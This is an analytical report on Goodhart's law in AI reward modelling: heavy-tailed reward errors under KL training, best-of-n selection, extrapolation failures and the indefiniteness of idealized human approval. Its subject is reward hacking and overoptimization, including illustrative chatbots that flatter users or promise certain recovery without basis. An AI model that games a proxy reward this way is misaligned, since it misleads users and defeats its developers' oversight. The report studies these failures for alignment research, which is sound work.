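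By Theorem 1, for any heavy-tailed distribution there is another with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. For example, suppose the chance that an estimate exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. Estimates over a million then occur once in 10¹⁸ draws and average 1.5 million. If a new model produces such outputs once in 100,000 draws and otherwise behaves like the original, the average estimate rises by 15, while the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. A model that produces even higher estimates, but less often, can achieve the same gain with an even smaller divergence. With a standard normal estimate, raising the average by 15 requires a divergence of at least 15²/2, or 112.5.

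Theorem 2 covers the light-tailed case. If the KL divergence is bounded, so is the average of a light-tailed quantity, and that average approaches its original value as the divergence goes to zero. Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and are scored only on the finished text.

Together, the three results imply that when V is light-tailed and the estimate is heavy-tailed, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high average estimate while its KL divergence from the original model is near zero and its average V is no higher than the original's. V and X need not be independent, because a small divergence keeps the average V near the original model's however the error behaves.

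Theorem 4 covers the favorable case, and it does require V and X to be independent. If both are also light-tailed, V has no upper bound, and the distribution of U is continuous, the ideal trained model's average V grows without limit as the penalty β shrinks to zero. This happens because the ideal solution's multiplier, e^(U/β), equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so V is reweighted exactly as it would be if the estimate were perfect. However, the theorem's definition of light-tailed is slightly too broad. If X has an exponential tail of scale 1, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite once β is 1 or less, and no ideal solution exists. The argument holds at every β only if the tails are lighter than every exponential.

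Theorems 1 and 3 only show that bad models exist, and training might never find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the estimate and the KL divergence will both grow during training, which could let V grow as well. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or adjusts β to hold it near a target. Their toy model has three adjustable quantities: the quality of ordinary answers, the frequency of answers with enormous errors, and the size of those errors. Under a cap, making the errors larger uses up some of the allowed divergence, so the model must compensate by making such answers rarer or letting ordinary quality slip back toward the original model's. Once the average estimate is large, letting quality slip reduces it much less than making those answers rarer. This argument is informal, but it gives a plausible way for training to select the bad models.

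A chatbot with a limited output length can produce only finitely many texts, so their scores have a maximum and cannot be truly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its actual range. Scores from the two reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

### Why best-of-n escapes the severe form

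In the example above, the trick behind Theorem 1 makes an extreme output 10¹³ times as probable. Drawing n options makes any one output at most n times as probable, so best-of-n would need an n of 10¹³ to produce those million-point outputs once in 100,000 tries.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the chance of a score beyond ±t is at most 2e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some constants K and θ. When θ is below 1, this allows heavy tails but not power laws. They prove that the average score of the winner among n options then grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ). For θ = 1/2, going from a thousand options to a million roughly quadruples that bound. They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart in this setting.

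In one of their examples, a selector picks the highest-scoring of n options with probability c/ln n, for a fixed c, and otherwise picks at random. As n grows, the information its choices carry about the scores, measured by KL divergence, stays bounded. Yet for θ below 1 its average score rises without limit, so the protection is lost. For training, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large changes in an output's probability more heavily. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average score finite.

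All of these guarantees limit the growth of U but not the loss of V, and the result for bounded value covers some of the same tails. For example, if errors have a density proportional to e^(−√|x|), the winner's score grows slowly, but V still returns to the baseline. So best-of-n avoids runaway scores at a small KL divergence, but the search can still produce no gain in V.

Bounding the reward, which works for KL training, also does little here. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart in their sense, and a developer could bound the reward by squeezing all scores into a range from 0 to 1. But if the squeezing preserves the order of the scores, the same option still scores highest.

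### When bad options have noisier estimates

The earlier results in which V stayed at or above the baseline all assumed that good and bad options have the same error distribution. If the estimates for bad options are noisier, selection can do worse than chance even when every error is normally distributed with mean zero.

Gui and colleagues call the mechanism "scale beats shift". Let an option of value v have normal error with standard deviation σ(v). The logarithm of the density of an estimate s is then

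−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² + terms that do not grow with s

The spread of the noise, σ, affects the s² term, while the value itself appears only in the s term, so the s² term dominates when s is large enough. If V is bounded, σ changes continuously with v, and the noise is widest at a single value, then the value of the selected option converges to that value as selection becomes extreme. Best-of-n therefore converges on the worst options when those are the noisiest.

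A small difference in spread is enough. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of both kinds are normal, and correct answers have the higher mean but the smaller spread. Small searches then improve accuracy, because a typical correct answer outscores a typical incorrect one. Large searches lower it toward zero. The turning point is around

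n ≈ e^(gap² / (2 × difference in spread²))

where the gap is the difference between the two means. With a gap of 1 and spreads of 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for incorrect ones, this gives e⁸, or about 3,000. The result is extremely sensitive to the spreads. If incorrect answers had a spread of 1.5, the formula would give about 7, and with 1.1 it would give 5 × 10²¹, far beyond any search that anyone could run.

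Yano and colleagues derive the formula by setting the two groups' approximate top scores equal, and they present it as a rough scale, not the best n. The distinction matters in this example, where half of all options are correct. The chance that the winner is correct changes as follows:

| Options drawn | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 30 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 46% |
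| 1,000,000 | 32% |

Accuracy peaks near 30 options, a hundredth of the formula's figure, but doesn't fall below the baseline until somewhere above 30,000. Part of the discrepancy arises because the formula approximates the average highest of n standard normal draws as √(2 ln n). At n = 3,000 this gives 4, while the true average is about 3.55.

An ordinary benchmark of pairwise accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. It measures only how often the estimate favors the correct answer in a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and this estimate does so 73% of the time. Gui and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations where noise was greatest at low values. In four of six settings, V eventually declined as the search grew, and in the worst one it fell below its level under random selection within 512 options. One of the failing estimates still had a rank accuracy of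 0.83.

Bad answers are plausibly harder to score for human approval than good ones. Competent answers to an everyday question resemble one another, while bad ones range from obvious nonsense to flattery and confident falsehoods that many raters would like. A model trained on those raters' judgments might underrate some bad answers and overrate others by much more than it does with good ones. The reverse is also possible, since a brilliant answer can be as unfamiliar as a terrible one. If scoring errors vary more among good answers, the noise helps strong selection favor them.

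### Unbiased estimates and errors tied to value

Strong selection can fail to find options with very high V even when the estimate is right on average for every level of V and its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. A very high estimate is far more likely to come from a large error inside that range than from an option outside it that is actually that good. The expected V of the selected options therefore stays bounded as selection grows stronger.

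The correct limit is 1, not the stated 0. Between −1 and 1 the noise is normal with equal spread, so by the result for bounded value the selected options move to the top of that range. The counterexample still works, because V would have grown without bound if the noise had been equally wide for every option. Making the estimate perfect for the best options, with no other change, stops V at 1.

Selection can also take V below the baseline when the errors are unbiased. For example, an estimate might be exactly right for options with a V of 1, but 10 too high half the time and 10 too low the other half for options with a V of −1. The errors average zero at both levels, yet the highest estimate is 9, and only options with a V of −1 receive it. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a more general example by making the errors of bad options grow fast enough. The method works whenever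 V has a finite mean and no lower bound.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study how much the dependence between value V and error X matters. When V and X are jointly normal, it matters little. As long as V varies more than X, average V keeps rising with the threshold, whatever their correlation. They call this case benign because average V keeps rising even as the correlation between U and V among the selected options shrinks to zero.

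Their heavy-tailed example has a much worse outcome. V is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the error tends to be larger when V is smaller. The error follows a power law with shape b, so the chance that it exceeds x falls as 1/x^(b−1). As the threshold m rises, the average V of the selected options falls toward 0 in proportion to 1/m^(b−1). If the heavy-tailed error were independent of V, that average would return to 1 instead.

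Majka and El-Mhamdi observe that V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because 1/m^(b−1) shrinks more quickly when b is larger. Comparing errors at the same threshold can mislead, though, because a threshold of 100 is a much stricter selection when large errors are rarer. If selection is measured by the share of options that pass, V eventually falls at the same rate for every b, and the average V of the top fraction q is about q once q is small enough. The value of b determines when the fall begins. With b = 2 and a minimum error of 1, the top 1% of options by estimate already have an average V of only about 0.01. With b = 11, the error hardly varies among ordinary options, so the estimate tracks V almost perfectly and stronger selection finds better options over a very wide range of selection strengths. Huge errors become as common as huge values only among the top few options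 in 10¹⁶, and beyond that point V falls toward zero.

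## What changes when optimization leaves the cases the estimate was learned from?

This report has so far treated the error X as a random quantity with a fixed distribution, even where its tail is unknown. But a trained model's errors also depend on which cases its training data covers. If people rated only ordinary replies, their ratings constrain the estimate well for ordinary replies but only loosely for unusual ones. A search for very high estimates tends to find unusual replies, because ordinary ones rarely score that high.

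This problem is called extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant compare to out-of-sample prediction in statistics. It has two variants. In *model insufficiency*, one relationship between estimate and target holds everywhere, but the learned version is too simple to match it far from the data. In a *change of regime*, the relationship itself changes beyond some point.

### Too much reassurance

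Suppose a model learns from ordinary conversations how much people approve of reassurance. Let r be the amount of reassurance in a reply, and let idealized approval be

V = r − r²/10

Approval peaks at r = 5, and beyond r = 10 people would rather have had no reassurance. Ordinary replies are spread evenly from r = 0 to r = 2, where the curve is nearly straight. The best-fitting line there is about U = 0.8r + 0.07. Over ordinary replies, this estimate is off by at most 0.07, and its correlation with V is 0.998.

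| Reassurance r | Estimate U | Idealized approval V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 4.07 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 8.07 | 0 |
| 15 | 12.07 | −7.50 |

The baseline is 0.87, so a reply with r above about 9 is worse than a random ordinary one. A search for the highest U selects the most reassuring reply it can find.

An estimate that fits the observed cases can fail outside them because its model is too simple, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Their example is a learner that fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests answer length as a realistic case. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The paper also reports that optimized models wrote very long answers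 where people would have preferred short ones.

For a change of regime, Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. The link between measured speed and storm damage then differs above that speed. Something similar could happen with approval. Suppose a model scores answers to health worries, and that careful, kind and honest answers earn scores up to 8, all of them deserved. Only replies that promise a certain recovery score higher, and people who knew the promise was baseless would take off 6 points:

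V = U when U ≤ 8, and V = U − 6 when U > 8

The best honest answer has a V of 8. A reply that scores 10 has a V of 4, and one that scores just above 8 has a V of about 2. The ratings of honest answers contain no evidence of this drop.

### How this differs from noise

In the normal case, part of the winning option's score is luck, and the relation between U and V is the same at the top as in the middle. The reassurance example involves no luck, because every reply with the same r has the same U and the same V. The failure comes entirely from using the line where nobody checked it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, compares this difference to the one between interpolation and extrapolation. It warns that a proxy may show no sign of failure under weak optimization and then fail once optimization is strong enough.

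Collecting more ratings of the same kind reduces the noise that comes from having too few. How much it helps with extrapolation depends on the variant. Suppose the developer of the reassurance model knows that the true curve is quadratic, and individual ratings scatter around V with a standard deviation of 1. About 4,500 ratings of ordinary replies would be enough to detect the bend at two standard errors. The prediction for r = 10 would still have a standard error of about 4 points, and reducing that to half a point would take some 290,000 ratings. A developer who didn't know the curve's shape could not count on even that many ratings to make the prediction accurate. In the health example, ratings of replies below 8 would not help at all, however many the developer collected.

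Data from the new region is another matter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* models the true score after training as d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The paper reads regressional loss from α and attributes β mostly to extremal Goodhart. Now suppose developers split the distance into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh ratings for each. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), so the total is

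d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Extra rounds therefore add βd ln k and leave the α term unchanged. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add across rounds, which the paper did not test.

Even a larger data set of the original kind supports stronger optimization only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider responses whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. They prove that no method using M pairwise comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K can gain more than

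σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the second limit is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any other response, so on average the others are worth only the baseline. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that limit from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. Real reward models do generalize from one response to similar ones, so the independence assumption is harsh. Yet when Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger one, gains followed the predicted pattern closely.

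The advice about what to choose also changes. With equal normal noise, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but in the reassurance example the best reply has an estimate of 4.07, and many worse replies have higher estimates. For such cases, Garrabrant advised choosing an option with a high estimate, but not one so high that the option belongs to a drastically different domain. Someone with good enough beliefs about unfamiliar options could in principle correct the estimate. But *Embedded Agency* asks whether any such beliefs can be trusted to anticipate the flaws in proposals that were optimized to look good according to those same beliefs.

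Extrapolation errors can also cause larger losses than normal noise does. When an estimate with normally distributed noise has a correlation of 0.9 with idealized approval, optimizing it loses a tenth of the attainable gain, however large the search. Losses from extrapolation have no such limit and depend on how bad the reachable options are. Underestimates of unfamiliar options do not offset these losses, because a search tends to select overestimated ones.

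### A difference of kind or of degree?

Garrabrant disagreed with some readers of the taxonomy who suspected that extremal Goodhart was only regressional Goodhart with bigger errors, and offered a geometric example. The example starts with the tilted cloud of options in which U and V are normal, and removes everything beyond a certain distance from the center, treating those options as impossible. With a correlation of 0.9 and a radius of 3 standard deviations, this removes only about 3% of the cloud, and the correlation among the remaining options is still about 0.88.

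Selecting for higher U raises average V at first, to a peak of about 1.69 at an estimate of 2.1, which roughly one option in 200 exceeds. Beyond that, the boundary curves inward and average V falls to 1.46 at an estimate of 2.5, 0.68 at 2.9, and exactly 0 at 3, the highest estimate possible. In the uncut cloud, average V would have kept rising. Noise makes a search miss the best option, but because of the boundary, searching harder past the peak finds options that are worse on average.

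*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* takes the distinction further, arguing that the regressional kind is not Goodhart's law. If taller players are better at basketball on average at every height, then height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a measure among the very tall. Manheim replied that his later work had either conceded or addressed such points. The objection seems right about the normal case, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and equal normal noise causes no such collapse.

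Treating the error as a random variable makes the distinction harder to draw, though. Garrabrant's trimmed cloud is also a joint distribution of U and V, one in which X is large near the right-hand edge. And a rise followed by a fall in V doesn't prove that any relationship has changed, because heavy-tailed noise that is independent of V produces the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* infers from its own downturns that either the noise was not well behaved or another type of Goodhart was at work, and says only that its authors expect the extremal type to be mainly responsible.

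A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how much depends on the observer. A model gives one of three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Share of draws | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88. Under best-of-n, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.84 at n = 4, falls below its starting point at n = 19, and approaches 0.4 as answer C becomes almost certain to appear among the draws. In a test of 30 draws, there is a better-than-even chance that C never appears, and a tester who hadn't seen it would call the failure extremal. After 10,000 draws, the tester would have seen C about 200 times and could describe the same failure as an ordinary error that depends on value.

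The difference is therefore one of degree when the options come from one fixed source, because both effects are features of a single joint distribution that enough samples would reveal. It becomes a difference in kind when the optimizer gets its options from a new source. The errors there follow a different distribution, and good performance on the old source does not limit how large they can be.

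### Accurate everywhere, or accurate on average

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with Eli Tyre, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that an imperfect estimate can still be safe to optimize. He claims that Goodhart problems concern generalization rather than approximation, because an approximation that is accurate everywhere doesn't have them.

The proof takes one line. Suppose U is within ε of V for every option. Let a be the option with the highest V, and b the option with the highest U. Then

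V(b) ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ V(a) − 2ε

The first step holds because U overrates b by at most ε, the second because b has the highest estimate, and the third because U underrates a by at most ε. So maximizing U loses at most 2ε, and it can lose that much. With ε = 0.05, an option worth 0.80 and one worth 0.70 can both have an estimate of 0.75, and the search may pick the worse one. The proof doesn't depend on the number of options or the shape of any distribution, so the guarantee holds even under unlimited optimization.

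The proof also uses the estimate's error at only two options, a and b, so the estimate doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. It can underrate a terrible option by any amount, or overrate it, as long as that option's estimate stays below the best option's. Wentworth mentions this kind of loophole, noting that larger errors are sometimes acceptable where both the approximation and the true value are very low.

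Tyre was not convinced that approximation is harmless. At 20, Tyre had tried to maximize the number of pages read per day, and drifted toward light, quick books. That didn't seem like a failure to generalize to an exotic domain, since light books are familiar. The example doesn't contradict the bound, because pages per day is a poor approximation to the value of reading for light books, so the metric was never within a small ε of the goal. But it does show that "generalization" is a slightly misleading word for the requirement. An estimate can be badly wrong about familiar options too, and a search will find those just as readily.

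Developers rarely know the largest error because they usually measure the average error. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average error of 0.05 could mean an error of 0.05 on every option, or perfect estimates for 19 options in 20 and an error of 1 on the twentieth. Suppose that, in the second case, the accurately rated options have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the others are worth 0 but have an estimate of 1. The baseline is then 0.475. Under best-of-n, average V peaks at 0.65 when n = 4, drops below the baseline at n = 14, and is about 0.08 at n = 50. If no error exceeded 0.05, the winner could never fall more than 0.10 short of the best option in the batch.

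A low average error does give some protection if the search is weak. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use δ² for a reward model's mean squared error over the original model's responses. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as probable as before, so the mean squared error of the selected responses is at most nδ², and their average error is at most δ√n. For δ = 0.05, that limit is 0.5 at n = 100 and 1, the whole scale, at n = 400. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow at about that rate. Their bound also has a term that shrinks as n grows, because larger batches are more likely to contain a good response. The best n is therefore an intermediate value, which a developer may have no way of knowing.

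*Embedded Agency* describes quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of options. If the average error over the trusted set is at most c, the average overestimate of the selected options is at most c/f, because in the worst case all the error could be in that top fraction. With c = 0.05, this limit is 0.1 for the top half and 1 for the top twentieth, which is no protection on a scale from 0 to 1.

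### Why planning gets there sooner

These limits hold because best-of-n and quantilization choose only among options that a familiar source already produces, and can raise an option's probability only by a limited factor. A system that builds plans has neither restriction.

Suppose a plan has ten steps with a hundred alternatives for each, and its estimate is the sum of its steps' scores. Suppose also that a language model, writing plans in its usual way, would choose the highest-scoring alternative at each step 1% of the time. The model would write the top-scoring plan once in 10²⁰ attempts. Among a thousand sampled plans, the one with the most top-scoring steps typically has two. A planner that scores the alternatives one step at a time finds the top plan after 1,000 evaluations. This makes the plan 10²⁰ times more likely than under the model's usual writing, whereas best-of-n, for about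 the same effort, can make a plan at most a thousand times more likely.

None of the ten steps is especially strange on its own, and people may have rated plans containing each of them, but nobody has seen all ten combined. If a plan's true value depends on how its steps interact, an estimate learned from ordinary plans can miss that entirely, as the straight line missed the bend in the reassurance curve.

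Sampling and searching can give different results even for one-word answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The vocabularies ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and included fragments of code and variations of blank space. The tokens that chat models were most likely to produce were mostly common openers such as "The" and "A". The exhaustive search turned up some sensible answers, with one reward model scoring variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest. But the rankings differed starkly between reward models, even those from the same developer, so the models cannot all be close to V across the whole vocabulary.

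Multi-step problems give more direct evidence. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares repeated sampling with a search in which a learned verifier guides the choice of steps. The guided search did better with few samples, in one comparison by over 20%, but its advantage shrank and then reversed as the number of samples grew. With one type of verifier, repeated sampling overtook it at 4 samples and led by about 20% at 32. The reversal was worse on harder problems and on problems unlike the verifier's training data. The language models tested are old, and a wrong proof differs from a plan people would disapprove of, but the results fit the idea that guiding every step by a learned estimate exposes its errors sooner than sampling does.

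How soon a planner moves beyond familiar plans depends on where it gets its alternatives. A planner that considers only steps to which a language model assigns high probability stays closer to familiar plans than one that considers every possible action, but a long enough chain of likely steps can still produce an unfamiliar plan.

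## Does idealized approval have a definite value for outcomes nobody has judged?

In the reassurance example, the estimate was a straight line and idealized approval was assumed to follow a curve, but real people's judgments don't provide such a curve. For a strange enough outcome, two equally informed and careful people might reach opposite verdicts, and so might one person who reflected in two different ways. Then neither V nor the error, U − V, would have a single value for that outcome.

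### Agreement on ordinary cases

In 2018 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, built on Lewis's essay about tails to set out a well-known version of this worry, starting with happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank highest on positive emotion and African countries on meaning in life. Children learn the word "happy" from easy cases where these measures agree, such as a millionaire with a loving family or a prisoner in chronic pain. One child may end up using the word mostly for life satisfaction and another mostly for positive emotion, without either noticing the difference.

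Suppose satisfaction and emotion are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9. One child's concept of happiness gives satisfaction a weight of 2/3 and emotion 1/3, and the other child's reverses the weights. They disagree about which of two random people is happier only about 5% of the time. Now suppose a planner can add 30 units of improvement, divided between the two measures in any way. Putting everything into satisfaction is worth 20 by the first child's concept and 10 by the second's, and putting everything into emotion is worth 10 and 20. Each child therefore thinks the other's ideal plan achieves half of what was possible.

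Alexander thought the problem was worse for morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But taken to extremes, their views lead to different outcomes. In his examples, utilitarianism leads to a universe filled with rats on heroin, and religion leads to people singing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compared these views to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track for several stops, where passengers don't need to know which line they are on, and then end in different cities.

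Someone might approve of feeding a hungry family because pleasure is good, or because people should be able to live the lives they choose. Both principles also imply that curing diseases is good and robbing the poor is bad, so such judgments support them equally, no matter how many we collect. But a universe of rats drugged to feel pleasure is close to ideal by the first principle and among the worst possible outcomes by the second, because no people are left to choose anything.

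This shows that ordinary judgments don't determine which principle to extend, but it doesn't yet show that V is indefinite. V is people's considered verdict on the outcome itself, and nearly everyone who considers the rats rejects them. So in Alexander's most vivid example, V is fairly clear and a simple theory gets it wrong. His argument is stronger where people feel torn. He suggests that a person's morality may amount to following all the lines at once, so that every destination seems repugnant once they separate. In such a case, V is definite only if further reflection would settle the conflict, and settle it the same way each time.

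### Reflection that could end in two places

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value. The definition of V is less ambitious, since it concerns only what people would approve of and not what is really good. But it relies on the same kind of hypothetical reflection, so most of the problems Carlsmith raises apply to it too.

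Idealized approval can depend on the order in which a person learns things. A person might eventually read every book and hear every argument, yet reach a different conclusion depending on which came first. As a toy model, suppose someone starts out neutral about a possible future, at 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. One experience moves them halfway from their current position toward 10, and another moves them halfway toward −10. If the favorable experience comes first, they go to 5 and then to −2.5, so they end up opposing the future. If it comes second, they go to −5 and then to 2.5, so they end up supporting it.

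If this is only a bias toward recent experience, good reflection would remove it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes how a careful test of someone's favorite ice cream might do so, by cleansing the palate between flavors and varying their order. In the toy model, averaging over both orders gives 0. This works for ice cream because the palate recovers between spoonfuls, but some experiences change the person who has to do the judging. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn them into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Before reading it, the altruist sees it as something like brainwashing, but afterwards would see it as a revelation. Requiring that the altruist has "reflected well" doesn't settle whether they should read it.

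Shemmer (2011) describes a similar case in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, where a person's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. If information permits two verdicts, adding more of the same kind won't rule out either one.

Carlsmith also doubts that people's own views about how to reflect can give idealized approval a definite value. People may be as torn about the method as about the outcome. Asking which method they would choose after ideal reflection is circular, like using the best voting system to count a vote on which voting system is best. It also isn't enough that the person a method produces would approve of it, because successful brainwashing meets that condition too.

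### The older debate about full information

Philosophers encountered these difficulties long before anyone applied them to AI. In the 1980s, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that such accounts are unworkable, and Connie Rosati published a related critique the following year.

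As Shemmer summarizes their shared objection, a fully informed judge would have to know what each possible life is like for the person living it. To compare those lives, the judge would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, which nobody can do. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. A person can try licorice ice cream without their tastes changing, but fully appreciating either of these lives takes a certain sort of character. A judge who could appreciate both would have to be too changeable to have a stable personality on which to base a preference.

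The judge could try the lives one after another. *Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of Sobel's 1994 argument, distinguishes two versions. If the judge remembers the earlier lives, they affect how the later ones feel, so the judge no longer experiences what the original person would have. If the judge forgets each life before starting the next, verdicts given at different times may contradict one another, and some method is then needed to combine them.

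Norlin replied that Rosati had not shown such a judge to be impossible, and that her arguments apply only to accounts that require *full* information, not to those based on what a person would want after learning everything they are capable of learning. Since V requires people only to be informed, the impossibility objection does not apply to it. But this makes V less definite, because there are many ways to be well informed without knowing everything, and someone has to choose what the judges learn.

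A dispute about why anyone should idealize at all helps explain why the selection is hard to settle. David Enoch compares idealized judgment to a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong. In a 2009 article, Sobel replies that information still has a purpose, since it gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. That seems a good reason to prefer informed approval to uninformed approval. But if two well-informed people disagree about V, they may have nothing further to check, unlike people whose watches disagree, who can check the sun.

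Some outcomes also change the people who judge them. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. An AI system's plan could have the opposite effect, producing people who approve of whatever it did to them. Their approval would be a poor guide to what people would have said beforehand, and people could be "informed and reflective" both before and after the change.

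John Wentworth's proof that an estimate within ε of V everywhere is safe to optimize assumes that V has a value everywhere. He has remarked elsewhere that it may not. Far from familiar situations, a person and someone else may have very different ideas of what would satisfy that person's values. In the hard version of the problem, he wrote, even the person's own interpretation of those values has no clearly privileged form.

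### How much remains definite?

None of this establishes that different paths of reflection actually lead to different conclusions. Nobody has run the experiment, and Carlsmith allows that many paths may converge. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that human values have a generative rational structure, so an AI could infer unknown values from known ones as well as from behavior. For example, someone who wants honesty from doctors because they need to make their own decisions will probably want it from a new kind of adviser too. Such inferences could extend V well beyond the cases people have judged. They help less when two of a person's reasons have always supported the same judgment and now conflict, as pleasure and choice do in the rat case, unless the person's other values establish which reason matters more.

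A more modest reply is that V can be definite for some outcomes without being definite for all. Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, even if they disagreed about much else. A reader of *Against utilitarianism* made the same point by comparing two day-long lives, Alice's spent reading a good book and Bob's spent being beaten up by angry baboons. Anyone can see without a theory that Alice's is better. The reconstruction's author replied that anyone can also see that some computer programs will halt, although no method can settle the question for every program. That is a fair defense of Sobel, who was criticizing a general theory, but the author still concedes that some comparisons have clear answers, which is what matters here.

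Another reader compared the unclear cases to baldness. A definition of "bald" is worse if it draws a sharp line between two nearly identical heads, and an account of well-being can likewise leave some pairs of lives unranked.

One can make this precise by replacing the single number V with a set of verdicts, one for each plausible way of becoming informed and reflecting. One option is definitely better than another if it ranks higher in every verdict, even if their ranges of scores overlap. Suppose one way of reflecting gives two options scores of 6 and 5, and another gives them scores of 2 and 1. The first option is definitely better, although its scores range from 2 to 6 and the second option's range from 1 to 5.

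The weak point is the word "plausible". Some process could produce a person who loves eating bricks, and excluding that process requires judging which changes count as reflection and which as damage. That judgment is easy for bricks. In Carlsmith's hardest case, a giant version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy recommends a world of intricate mirrors, which perform computations no present human could understand, over a world of happy puppies. The mirror world is probably not conscious, and the giant says it is "kind of like happiness". Present-day people can hardly tell whether the giant has seen something precious or has lost touch with everything they care about.

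### What counts as an error

As a made-up example, suppose people could reflect in two equally good ways, and a model has learned to estimate their approval on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Outcome | Estimate U | First verdict | Second verdict | Overestimate on both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disease disappears | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Everyone lives to eat bricks | 9 | −10 | −9 | at least 18 |
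| Everyone is content and nobody strives | 9 | 7 | −6 | at least 2 |
| The world of mirrors | 9 | 9 | −3 | 0 |

The model is plainly wrong about the bricks. It is also wrong about the contented world, but only 2 points of that error are certain, because the first verdict is 7. The other 13 points are the difference between the first verdict and the second, which were reached by different ways of reflecting. For the mirrors, the estimate matches one verdict and exceeds the other by 12.

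Better learning can remove the definite part of an error but not the indefinite part. If two verdicts on an outcome differ by D, any estimate must be at least D/2 away from one of them. The verdicts on the mirrors are 9 and −3, so that distance is at least 6 points. An estimate of 3 would be exactly 6 points from both, but it would match nobody's considered view. Developers could instead collect judgments only from people who had reflected in the first way. The model would then learn to give the mirrors a 9 and would pass every test those people set. In the earlier split between misprediction and human error, the indefinite part belongs to A − V, since only V is indefinite.

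The lack of a definite value for some outcomes does not excuse ordinary failures. Under any reasonable form of reflection, people would disapprove of a chatbot that tells a patient without any basis that recovery is certain, or one that flatters a user into ending a friendship. Best-of-n selection among everyday answers mostly involves outcomes for which V is definite enough. The problem grows when a system plans large changes to how people live, because reflective people might disagree about its highest-scoring plans.

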